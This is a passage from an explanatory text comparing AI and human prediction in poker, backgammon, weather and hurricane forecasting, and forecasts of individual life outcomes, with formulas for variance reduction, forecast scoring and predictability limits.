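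The simulator ran over 40 million turns a second on one graphics processor. When Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 games from the public site, every square matched on every turn. All three programs had exact copies of their games. Ataraxos and the Generals.io program used them to practise, while Obscuro used one to search ahead and scored positions with Stockfish. In these games, the programs gained a large lead over the best people despite the hidden information.

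AI has taken longer to master some games with hidden information. Clubic notes that a program beat world champions at bridge in 2022, but only in a simplified version that left out the bidding, the stage when partners exchange information about their cards. In Diplomacy, where players negotiate alliances and often break them, Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top 10 per cent of an online league, and its creator described it as human-level. A simulator can reproduce the rules of Diplomacy exactly, but not how a particular person will respond to a promise.

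### Removing luck from poker scores

In Texas hold'em, players bet on two private cards each and on shared cards that the dealer reveals in stages. Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals in one-on-one games in January 2017. The contest lasted 120,000 hands, according to Fortune (2019). The professionals played in parallel from morning to evening for 20 days, competing for a $200,000 prize pool.

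An earlier match shows why so many hands are needed. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports that the program Claudico lost to four professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands. (The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that open each hand.) Professionals consider that margin huge, yet after 80,000 hands the result was only borderline statistically significant.

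Burch and colleagues simulated a million hands between two programs and found that the result of a single hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. Claudico's opponents had an average edge of 0.09 big blinds per hand. If their hands varied about as much as the simulated ones, detecting that edge would take about 163,000 hands, by the sample-size formula used earlier for forecasters. By comparison, a chess player who wins 85 per cent of decisive games needs about 14 decisive games to show an edge.

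Much of the variation comes from the cards, and the rules of poker make it possible to estimate how much. AIVAT, the method that Burch and colleagues introduced, compares each card with the cards that could have come instead. Suppose a program can expect to win 2 big blinds before the last card, and the actual card raises this to 10. The program was lucky by 8 big blinds, so AIVAT subtracts 8 from its result. An unlucky card leads to an addition. For cards that everyone can see, the correction is:

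corrected result = actual result − sum of (estimated value after the card − average estimated value over all possible cards)

The part in brackets averages zero over all possible cards, so the correction can't favour either side in the long run, as long as the researchers choose the value estimates before they see the hands. This holds even if the estimates are poor, although poor estimates remove less of the luck.

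AIVAT applies the same correction to the program's own random choices, because the program's developers know how likely it was to bet or fold. It also averages over the private cards the program might have held, since the opponent couldn't see them and would have acted the same way whichever cards the program held. Nobody knows the probabilities behind a person's choices, so AIVAT can't remove the luck in those choices from the score.

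In the simulated games, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 68 per cent, which cuts the number of hands needed by a factor of about ten. Establishing an edge as large as the one over Claudico would then take about 16,000 hands instead of 163,000. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that the technique worked even better with DeepStack, another strong program for two-player poker.

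*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) presented Pluribus, a program for six-player poker whose evaluation depended on AIVAT. Pluribus played 10,000 hands against professionals, five at a time. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* reported that it won money from them, though at a lower rate than Libratus had. But *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) explains that Pluribus actually lost chips overall, and that only the AIVAT correction showed it to be the better player.

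Pluribus, which Facebook AI developed with Carnegie Mellon, won by a corrected margin of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, according to Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em*. Facebook AI describes this as about $5 a hand if each chip were worth a dollar, and reports that professionals consider such a margin decisive. The statistical evidence was less decisive, because the standard error was 25 thousandths of a big blind. At the 5 per cent level, the margin is significant in a one-sided test but narrowly misses significance in a two-sided one.

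A second experiment supports the result. Carnegie Mellon University reports that the professionals Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Discover reports that Pluribus won by 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand in this format, and by 25 thousandths against Ferguson.

Kim and Sandholm also show how researchers could misuse the method. They took the published Pluribus hands and adjusted the value estimates afterwards to make the corrected results vary as little as possible. All 14 players, including Pluribus, then appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. By adjusting the estimates in other ways, they could produce apparent proof that a given player had won or had lost. They do not dispute the original result for Pluribus, but they conclude that researchers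 must finalize the estimates before seeing the data.

### Backgammon

Backgammon has dice but no hidden information. Self-play works well with dice because a simulator can roll them as often as needed. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, which he described in 1995, is the earliest program that Sokota and colleagues cite for combining search with learning from wins and losses.

Players often judge backgammon by *error rate*, which is how much winning chance a player gives away through inferior moves. A lucky roll raises a player's chances and an unlucky one lowers them, but these effects average zero. Between two players who start level, only the errors shift the average result:

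program's winning chance = 50% + the human's errors − the program's errors

Suppose a strong human gives away 6 percentage points per game and a program gives away 1. The program makes a sixth of the human's errors but wins only 55 per cent of the games. In a match to seven wins, the human still wins about 36 per cent of the time. By the standards used earlier, it would take about 780 games to show that the program is better. Even a program that never made a mistake would win just 56 per cent, because the human has only 6 points to lose. (These figures are an illustration, and they ignore the doubling of stakes and the wins that count for more than one point.)

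In chess, by contrast, a player who makes far fewer serious mistakes wins most of the decisive games. Dice make the backgammon program's advantage much harder to see in the results, though they don't make the program less accurate. A player can therefore be much more skilled than an opponent and still have a low winning rate.

Error rates reveal the difference sooner, but they require a standard for what counts as an error. In practice players compare their moves with those of a strong program, and this method can't reveal a program's mistakes when it is judged against itself. AIVAT avoids this problem because inaccurate estimates leave more luck in the score but don't favour either player. However, it requires the probabilities of the events that could have happened instead, which we know exactly for cards and dice but not for a scandal that could have changed an election.

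## Weather forecasting

Weather forecasters can't replay a storm to see how else it might have gone, as a poker program can redeal the cards, and they can't measure the atmosphere everywhere at once. But they know the physical laws that drive the weather, have detailed records going back decades, and can check yesterday's forecast against today's weather. AI systems have used these advantages to overtake the best physics-based forecasts on most measures. In 2025, one also predicted hurricane paths more accurately than the US government's forecasters at most lead times.

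### From measurements to a forecast

Every forecast starts with an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites leave gaps, so agencies begin with a forecast from a few hours earlier and correct it with the new measurements. Meteorologists call this *data assimilation*. For a single temperature at a single place, the correction is:

estimate = earlier forecast + K × (measurement − earlier forecast)

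K = forecast error variance ÷ (forecast error variance + measurement error variance)

Suppose the earlier forecast was 14°C with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer with a typical error of 1 degree reads 16°C. K is 0.8, so the estimate is 15.6°C. Its typical error is about 0.9 degrees, smaller than that of either source alone. Real systems correct millions of values together, and a measurement in one place also improves the estimates around it.

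A physics model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each box will change over the next few minutes. It then repeats the calculation from the new state until it reaches the end of the forecast. The equations are well established, but the model can only roughly approximate clouds and gusts smaller than a box. The leading physics models come from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an agency that many European countries fund jointly. A supercomputer took about an hour to produce the ECMWF's single high-resolution ten-day forecast, HRES.

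A learned model also forecasts in steps, but it uses a neural network trained on past weather instead of the equations. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a model of this kind built by DeepMind. The model takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and then uses that prediction as input for the next step. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes less than a minute on one specialised chip. Each state covers about a million points around the globe, 28 kilometres apart at the equator, with 227 numbers at each point.

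The researchers trained GraphCast to reduce its squared error on 39 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. They first trained it to predict one step ahead and gradually extended this to twelve steps, or three days. This made longer forecasts more accurate on average but also blurrier. If a storm is equally likely to pass 100 kilometres north or south of a town, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error shows a faint storm spread across both paths, even though the real storm will take only one.

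Small errors in the starting state grow over time, and a single forecast can't show how uncertain it is. So agencies run an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. If 10 of 50 forecasts bring a storm ashore, the chance of landfall is roughly 20 per cent. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, ENS, has 50 of these forecasts.

*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) introduced a learned model that produces an ensemble of forecasts without blurring. The model starts from random noise and repeatedly refines it with a neural network into a plausible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead. It does this 30 times to reach 15 days. Different noise gives a different but equally sharp forecast, so a storm may move north in one forecast and south in another.

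### Tests against physics models

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on the weather of 2018, which GraphCast had not trained on. GraphCast had the lower error on 90.3 per cent of 1,380 targets. On a standard measure of large-scale air pressure patterns, its error was about 7 to 14 per cent lower. Most of the targets on which it did worse were in the stratosphere, which the researchers had given little weight in training.

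The targets are 69 quantities, such as temperature at a given height, each forecast at 20 ranges over the same year of weather, so they are not independent. The high percentage shows that GraphCast led on most targets, but its lead was modest. Blurring might also have given it an unfair advantage, because a blurry forecast scores well on squared error. When Lam and colleagues blurred each system's forecasts by the amount that suited it best, GraphCast still won on 88 per cent of targets.

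GenCast's test was stricter because it compared whole ensembles. Price and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities such as temperature. It adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold ("will it be at most 18 degrees?", "at most 19?" and so on). For an ensemble this works out as:

score = average distance from members to outcome − ½ × average distance between members

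A lower score is better. If two members predict 18 and 22 degrees and the outcome is 20, their average distance from the outcome is 2. The average distance between members is also 2, because the formula counts each member's zero distance from itself. Subtracting half of the second average from the first gives a score of 1. A single forecast of 22 would score 2, and members predicting 10 and 30 would score 5 because they are spread too widely.

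GenCast scored significantly better than ENS on 97.4 per cent of 1,320 targets in forecasts of 2019 weather. Its largest gains, often 10 to 30 per cent, came in the first few days of the forecasts. ENS had a small advantage because its starting states used observations from up to two hours later than GenCast's did. But ECMWF halved the grid spacing of ENS in 2023, so the result doesn't measure GenCast's lead over the current version.

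Both tests compared an AI model with a physics model. They didn't involve human forecasters, who normally adjust the output of such models.

ECMWF now runs its own learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics models. In the 2025 hurricane season, AIFS predicted storm tracks better than ECMWF's physics model but had essentially no skill at predicting wind speed, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). One explanation is that a hurricane's strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around its centre, and a blurry forecast weakens them. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* supports this. It found that a version trained over several forecast steps at a time, like the operational AIFS, greatly underestimated storm strength. Without that stage of training, the model kept most of the improvement in track and predicted strength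 better than the physics model beyond 36 hours.

Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, proposed adjusting AIFS's intensity forecasts after the model has produced them. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that the correction cut the error in wind speed to about a third of its original size in tests on 2025 storms. So far the correction applies only to the single forecast, not to the AIFS ensemble.

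### Hurricanes and the people who forecast them

Hurricane forecasts allow AI models to be compared with human forecasters. The US National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast of each storm's position and maximum wind every six hours, up to five days ahead. After the season, its staff compare these forecasts with their best reconstruction of what the storm did. The forecasters consult dozens of models, which included AI models for the first time in the 2025 season. The comparison is therefore with people who use models, and nobody issues hurricane forecasts without them.

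*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the official forecasts for 2025 with the average of Google DeepMind's ensemble and with many other models, on the same storms at the same times. The table gives average errors for forecasts made one, three and five days ahead.

| 2025 season | Official forecast | DeepMind | ECMWF physics model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, position (nautical miles) | 31.1 / 81.4 / 168.5 | 26.4 / 66.5 / 173.1 | 37.8 / 102.7 / 174.5 |
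| Eastern Pacific, position (nautical miles) | 27.3 / 52.6 / 111.9 | 27.5 / 45.3 / 87.3 | 35.1 / 71.0 / 136.1 |
| Atlantic, wind speed (knots) | 9.3 / 14.6 / 20.4 | 9.4 / 14.6 / 21.9 | 14.8 / 29.6 / 35.3 |
| Eastern Pacific, wind speed (knots) | 7.9 / 10.5 / 14.2 | 8.6 / 12.9 / 16.7 | 12.6 / 20.3 / 26.0 |

DeepMind's three-day forecasts for the Atlantic had a position error 18 per cent lower than the official forecasts'. At five days, the official forecasts had a slightly lower position error in the Atlantic, but DeepMind's was 22 per cent lower in the eastern Pacific. The official forecasters predicted wind speed about as well as DeepMind in the Atlantic and better in the eastern Pacific.

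Cangialosi and colleagues also report skill, which is the percentage by which a forecast reduces the error of a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

The baseline forecast of a storm's position uses only the storm's recent movement and the behaviour of past storms. Its average error three days ahead in the Atlantic was 293.5 nautical miles. The official forecast's error was 72 per cent lower, and DeepMind's was 77 per cent lower. Most of the reduction came from methods that forecasters already had, and AI removed part of the remaining error.

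These averages come from few storms. The three-day Atlantic comparison covers 103 forecasts but only about eleven storms, and the five-day comparison covers 59 forecasts.

The comparison is fair to the forecasters because it includes only model output they could have used. A large physics model that starts from noon observations finishes about an hour after the official forecast goes out, so the centre scores the model's previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position.

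The forecasters value steadiness as well as accuracy. Officials deciding whether to evacuate a coast need a forecast that doesn't swing back and forth every six hours, so the forecasters move their track gradually and accept some extra error. Local 10 reports that DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, jumped about before settling on the right track. DeepMind had the lower average error, but James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, judged that the official forecast had settled on the track faster. Part of DeepMind's lead may therefore be due to the forecasters putting steadiness ahead of accuracy.

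The forecasters did best when storms strengthened suddenly. The centre defines rapid intensification as a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Over the 2023–25 seasons, its forecasters detected more such cases than the models available to them. Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, told AFP that specialists judge a storm's structure from live aircraft and satellite data (The Straits Times, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026).

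DeepMind trained its hurricane model on global weather and nearly 5,000 past storms. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were about as accurate as other leading models' two-day forecasts, in both position and wind speed. It also says that scientists were surprised to see such a large gain with a grid spacing of 28 kilometres, because they had assumed that wind speed needed much finer detail. The model makes each six-hour step in one pass through its network, whereas GenCast needs 39 passes for each 12-hour step, according to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026). That speed made it practical to increase the ensemble from 50 members in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026.

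Preliminary results for 2026 are stronger still. Through 6 September, across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, DeepMind's position error at five days was up to 30 per cent lower than the official forecast's, according to Franklin. The two were about level on wind speed, where a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did best. Franklin and two people who wrote the official 2025 report are also co-authors of DeepMind's paper on the model, but they measure errors against positions that others can check. The centre published its 2025 verification in March 2026, and the official one for 2026 will cover few Atlantic hurricanes. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named storms in the Atlantic and only one hurricane, Isaias.

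It is also becoming harder to compare AI with forecasters, because in 2026 the centre added DeepMind's model to some of the combined forecasts that its specialists rely on. If the official forecast improves, part of the improvement will come from DeepMind's model.

### How far ahead anyone can forecast

The atmosphere is chaotic, so two nearly identical states develop into quite different ones. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) defines a *predictable time horizon* as the average time a forecast stays above a chosen accuracy. A stricter standard gives a shorter horizon, so a claim about how far ahead people can forecast needs to include the required accuracy.

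Chaos alone doesn't limit how far ahead forecasts can reach. If errors always doubled every two days, halving the error in the starting state would always gain two more days, and better instruments could extend forecasts indefinitely. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that there may still be a limit, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. An error in a single thundercloud can spread to the surrounding storm within about an hour, while an error in a large weather system takes days to affect a continent.

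Suppose an error takes a time τ to spread from one scale to a scale twice as large, and each halving of the scale multiplies that time by r, which is less than 1. An error that starts at a vanishingly small scale then reaches the largest scale after:

total time = τ + rτ + r²τ + … = τ ÷ (1 − r)

The sum is finite even though it has infinitely many terms. In a standard theory of turbulence, r is about 0.63. If the last and slowest stage takes five days, the total is about 13.5 days. Finer observations add only the short times at the smallest scales, so each improvement in the instruments extends the forecast by less than the one before. The sum is finite only if r is below 1. When the energy of the motion falls off more steeply toward small scales, r can equal 1, and the sum has no limit.

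Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks, but that limit doesn't apply to averages that change slowly. NOAA, the hurricane centre's parent agency, says it predicted the very strong El Niño of 2026, a warming of the tropical Pacific, months in advance.

Learned models provide a new way to test how far ahead weather can be predicted. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington took GraphCast forecasts for 2020 and calculated how each small change to the starting state would have altered the later error. They then adjusted the starting states to bring the forecasts closer to the observed weather. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent, and the forecasts remained more accurate than a simple long-term average for more than 30 days.

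Vonich and Hakim needed to know the outcome to choose the starting states, so nobody could have issued those forecasts in advance. They were testing whether some realistic starting state leads to a good forecast a month later. Because the adjustments might have corrected GraphCast's own mistakes as well as errors in the observations, the researchers also gave the adjusted states to a different learned model, Pangu-Weather. Its error fell by at most 21 per cent, at about four days, so much of the original gain was specific to GraphCast.

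A more basic objection is that learned models may not reproduce the rapid growth of small differences that Lorenz described. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig made very small changes to Pangu-Weather's starting state and found that the differences did not grow rapidly, whereas in physics models they do. If the real atmosphere behaved this way, better observations could extend forecasts indefinitely. GraphCast's grid is also too coarse to represent a single thundercloud. Long forecasts from such models therefore can't show whether the real atmosphere is predictable beyond two weeks, though they suggest that better estimates of the starting state could still improve forecasts within that period.

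The hurricane results give more direct evidence that forecasts had room to improve. In the eastern Pacific, the five-year average of the official position errors had levelled off in recent years. DeepMind's five-day position errors were then 22 per cent lower than the official forecast's on the same storms. The forecasters and their older models had stopped improving well before they reached the irreducible error, although the plateau could easily have looked like the limit of predictability.

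### What the models learned from, and what they had never met

A model can learn from noisy weather data because, although single outcomes are unreliable evidence, the random variation averages out over thousands of cases and the underlying pattern remains. ERA5 supplies about 57,000 global states at six-hour intervals over GraphCast's 39 training years, and every state shows the same physical laws at work in a million places. These laws don't change between 1985 and 2026, and forecasting a storm doesn't change its course.

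So far, the learned models also depend heavily on physics models. ERA5 has no gaps because ECMWF used a physics model to estimate the weather wherever measurements were missing. AI forecasts usually start from atmospheric states that agencies produce in the same way. The networks have replaced the step-by-step calculation of future weather, which was the slow and computationally intensive part.

This dependence on past data matters most for events without precedent. Price and colleagues tested GenCast on extreme heat, including temperatures that a place reaches about once in seven years. They assumed that preparing for such heat costs a twentieth of the damage it would prevent, so preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of that heat exceeds 5 per cent. Under this assumption, decisions based on GenCast had 1.9 times the economic value of decisions based on ENS. But 40 years of training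 data contain five or six such events at each place, so the test did not cover unprecedented heat.

In 2025, Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained versions of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on data without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above, then tested them on Category 5 storms. These versions forecast ordinary weather about as well as the model trained on all the data, but could not forecast the strongest storms accurately. When the researchers removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the model had some success with Category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

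AI models show the same weakness when forecasting record heat, cold and wind. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and another AI model, FuXi, with ECMWF's physics model on events that broke the records in the training data. The physics model had smaller errors at nearly every range. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors were larger when the old record was broken by a wider margin. A physics model's equations apply at 50 degrees as well as at 40, but a neural network has to extrapolate beyond its training examples.

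Both studies used AI models from 2023 or earlier that produce a single forecast, and newer ensembles may do better. Results from Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica at Category 5 in October 2025, are encouraging. NOAA reported that DeepMind's track forecasts were comparable to or slightly better than the official ones, and Google DeepMind says its model helped the centre predict the storm's rapid strengthening. But the model's training data included earlier Category 5 storms, so Melissa doesn't show whether newer models can forecast a storm stronger than any on record. An ensemble of 1,000 members will include such a storm only if the network can produce one.

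## Predicting what happens to individual people

Simple formulas matched experts at predicting what would happen to individual people before anyone had written a complete chess program. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared clinical prediction, in which a professional considers the case and gives an opinion, with statistical prediction, in which someone puts the facts into a formula. At that time, people did the calculations with a pencil or a desk calculator. The outcomes included success in training, parole violations and recovery from mental illness. In 19 of the 20 studies, the formula was at least as accurate as the professional.

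*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) extended the count to 136 studies and found that the formula was almost always as good as the expert or better. But its lead was usually small, about 10 per cent on average according to *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000). In that paper, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in 6 to 16 per cent. The two were roughly level in the rest. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered only mental health practitioners, in 67 studies, and also found formulas somewhat more accurate.

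Medical diagnosis is an exception. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) found that formulas rarely beat doctors. No formula both missed fewer cases of disease and cleared more patients than the doctors it was compared with. This may be because a doctor who examines a patient notices things that the formula leaves out.

Chess programs took about 50 years longer than these formulas to pass the best humans, but then kept pulling away.

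### Why a weighted sum can beat an expert

Most of these formulas are weighted sums. Someone gives each fact about a person a number, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. Experts are good at collecting the facts but less good at combining them. Psychologists describe the problem with the "lens model" equation, which in simplified form is:

expert's accuracy = accuracy of the best weighted sum × match between the expert's weights and the best ones × expert's consistency

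An expert's accuracy can be estimated by multiplying three correlations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose the best weighted sum has an accuracy of 0.5, the expert's weights match the best ones at 0.9, and the expert's consistency is 0.8 because tiredness or the previous case affects the judgement. The expert's accuracy is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.36. A formula that applies the expert's own weights the same way every time reaches 0.45. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg found this pattern among clinical psychologists judging personality-test profiles. For most of the psychologists, a formula fitted to their own past judgements was more accurate than they were.

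The exact weights matter less than one might expect. If two unrelated measurements on the same scale have best weights of 0.4 and 0.2, the best weighted sum has a correlation of 0.447 with the outcome. Weighting them equally still gives a correlation of 0.424, or 95 per cent of the best result. This makes simple formulas hard for an expert to beat, and it leaves little for a more sophisticated formula to gain unless the facts combine in a more complicated way than a weighted sum.

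The simplified equation leaves out any useful knowledge the expert has that isn't in the formula. Meehl's example was a man who goes to the cinema on a particular evening nearly every week. A formula would predict that he will go this week, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Experts lose this advantage if they treat too many ordinary cases as exceptions.

### Predicting who will be arrested again

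American courts use risk scores to help decide whom to release. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS, a commercial tool that produces these scores, with people who had no legal training. They recruited participants online to read short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, which gave each defendant's age, sex and criminal record. The participants then predicted whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years.

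Individual participants were right about 62 per cent of the time, and COMPAS was right 65 per cent of the time. A majority vote of the 20 people who had judged each defendant was right 67 per cent of the time, as was a formula that used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions. With 1,000 defendants, each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the test can't show whether COMPAS was more or less accurate than the majority vote or the formula.

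The test was easier for people than the decisions judges face. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, whereas a judge may not find out for years, or ever. Nearly half the defendants were arrested again, so a participant who assumed the chances were about even was close to the true rate.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. They then asked participants to predict, without feedback, which defendants would be arrested for violent crime. Only about 11 per cent of defendants were later arrested for one. Participants were right about 60 per cent of the time, while COMPAS was right 89 per cent of the time.

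That gap is less impressive than it looks, because answering "no" for every defendant would also have scored about 89 per cent. The participants did badly mainly because they expected far too many violent arrests, and feedback would have helped them correct this. But the rarity of violent crime can't explain all of the formulas' advantage. Formulas also did better when they and the participants were given fuller information about each defendant, which fits the idea that people have trouble combining many facts.

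### The Fragile Families Challenge

Machine learning can search thousands of variables for patterns that a weighted sum would miss. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) tested how much this helps. It used data from a study that follows children born in large US cities around 2000 and deliberately over-represents unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and the children, tested the children and visited their homes.

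The organisers gave participants 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age 9. Participants had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. The study's staff had already collected these outcomes but had not yet released them. Participants received the outcomes for half the families to train their models, and the organisers withheld the rest. The organisers calculated the final scores on three-eighths of all the families, whose outcomes no participant had seen.

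The organisers scored each model by R², which compares its errors with those of someone who always predicts the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors ÷ sum of squared errors when always predicting the training average)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average for everyone has an R² of 0. The best scores among the 160 teams were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and around 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² uses squared errors, a score of 0.19 means that the typical error in predicting a child's grades was only 10 per cent smaller than the error from guessing the average.

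Salganik and colleagues also built a simple model from four variables that an expert had picked. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born. The fourth was the same outcome, or a closely related measure, at age 9. The best of the 160 entries did only slightly better than this model, and its lead is a little overstated because the organisers used the same families to pick the winner and to score it.

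A prediction with a low R² can still be useful, especially for rare events. About 6 per cent of families in the training data had been evicted. Suppose a model correctly gave a tenth of families a 24 per cent risk of eviction and the rest a 4 per cent risk. Its R² would be only about 0.06, but the first group would be six times as likely to be evicted, which might be enough to decide where to send help. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV)*, a paper proposing a different measure of accuracy, warns that R² is hard to compare between outcomes that are not equally common.

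The teams used very different methods but tended to make large errors on the same families. The hardest cases to predict were those far from the average, such as children with unusually high or low grades. The Challenge didn't include human forecasters, so it doesn't show whether a teacher or social worker who knew the families would have done better.

### Why the predictions failed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, investigated the failure by interviewing 40 of the families. They chose many whose children's grades had been much higher or lower than the best model predicted. They also split the expected error into two parts:

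expected squared error = average variance among people with identical records + average of (prediction − true average for people with that record)²

The first part is the irreducible error. If two children have the same answers on all 12,942 variables but get different grades, no model can predict both correctly. The second part, *learning error*, comes from misestimating the average for each kind of record. The expected Brier score splits the same way.

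The interviews suggested three sources of irreducible error. One was events that happened after the last data were collected. Charles, a boy in the study, usually did well at his online school, but during the term whose grades the model was predicting, he studied in the basement, where he often played video games. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, and he reported 1.75. His mother then banned him from the basement and his grades recovered. Another source was facts that already existed but that nobody had recorded. For example, a girl named Lola got to school reliably during a chaotic period because an elderly neighbour got her ready every morning.

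The third source was rough measurement. In the survey at age 9, a girl called Hennessey described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest of four options. In her interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. A child whose mother was merely distant could have given the same survey answer. Hennessey's grades were far below the prediction.

Learning error was probably large too. Even if an expert reduced the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a model would have 500,500 weights to estimate, and the Challenge provided outcomes for just 2,121 training families. Data from more families would reduce learning error but leave irreducible error unchanged. More variables would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, because the model would have more to learn from the same number of families.

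Lundberg and colleagues could not measure how much each part contributed. Their interviews also took place after the outcomes were known, when it is easy to find a plausible reason for almost any grade. They took precautions, such as not telling the main interviewer the child's grades. They found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, which suggests that many causes were particular to individual families.

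### Newer models and richer data

The Challenge covered only six outcomes, so its organisers might have picked unusually hard ones. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026), Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31 per cent of outcomes, the selected model did no better than predicting the average.

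Some outcomes were much easier to predict, with R² reaching 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. But for the median outcome, complicated models improved R² by only 0.01 over a formula with a single variable. For height, a formula using only the child's sex had an R² of 0.33. When the researchers added the child's height percentile at age 9, the formula matched the complicated models' 0.62.

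Cantrell and colleagues used standard machine-learning methods and did not test the newer models that treat a life as a sequence of events. Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained one such model, life2vec, on Danish government records of jobs, income, moves and medical diagnoses, much as a language model is trained on sentences. They reported that it predicted deaths over the next four years about 11 per cent better than the strongest alternative.

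In 2025 Artem Shmatko and colleagues presented Delphi-2M, a model that uses health records to predict more than 1,000 diseases. They trained it on data from about 400,000 people in the UK Biobank study. Given one person who would develop a disease and one who would not, it assigned the higher risk to the first about 76 per cent of the time, averaged over diseases, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For predictions ten years ahead, the figure fell to about 70 per cent. The model was about as accurate as existing tools for single diseases, so its main advance was covering so many diseases at once.

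Language models can also use information that ordinary formulas can't. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) applied them to short essays that British children born in 1958 had written at age 11. The essays predicted cognitive ability and later education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or teachers' assessments. The study covers only one generation in one country.

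*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) rewrote survey records as descriptions of life events and used them to train an existing language model with 24 billion parameters. The idea is that the model already contains general knowledge about how lives unfold, so it has less to learn from a few thousand survey records. In principle that could reduce learning error, but it can't supply facts about a particular person that nobody recorded.

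### Missing data or a real limit?

Low scores may show only that researchers had the wrong data. Sara McLanahan, one of the Challenge's organisers, said that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020). The agreement between 160 teams doesn't settle which is true, because they all had the same data. About 73 per cent of the possible entries in that data were blank, some because a family had missed an interview and others because a question did not apply.

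A Dutch contest provides better evidence. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked 147 researchers to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used government registers of the whole population, which cover income, work, education, housing and family ties. Teams could also use a much smaller survey on health, values, relationships and whether people intended to have children.

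The organisers scored the predictions by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted parents who did have a child) and recall (the share of actual parents whom the model identified):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best survey model had a precision of 91 per cent and a recall of 66 per cent, for an F1 of 0.76.

| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data with known outcomes | about 4 million | 987 |
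| Formula using age, family situation and education | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Formula using stated intentions only | not available | 0.64 |
| Best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.88–0.96 | 0.86–0.94 |

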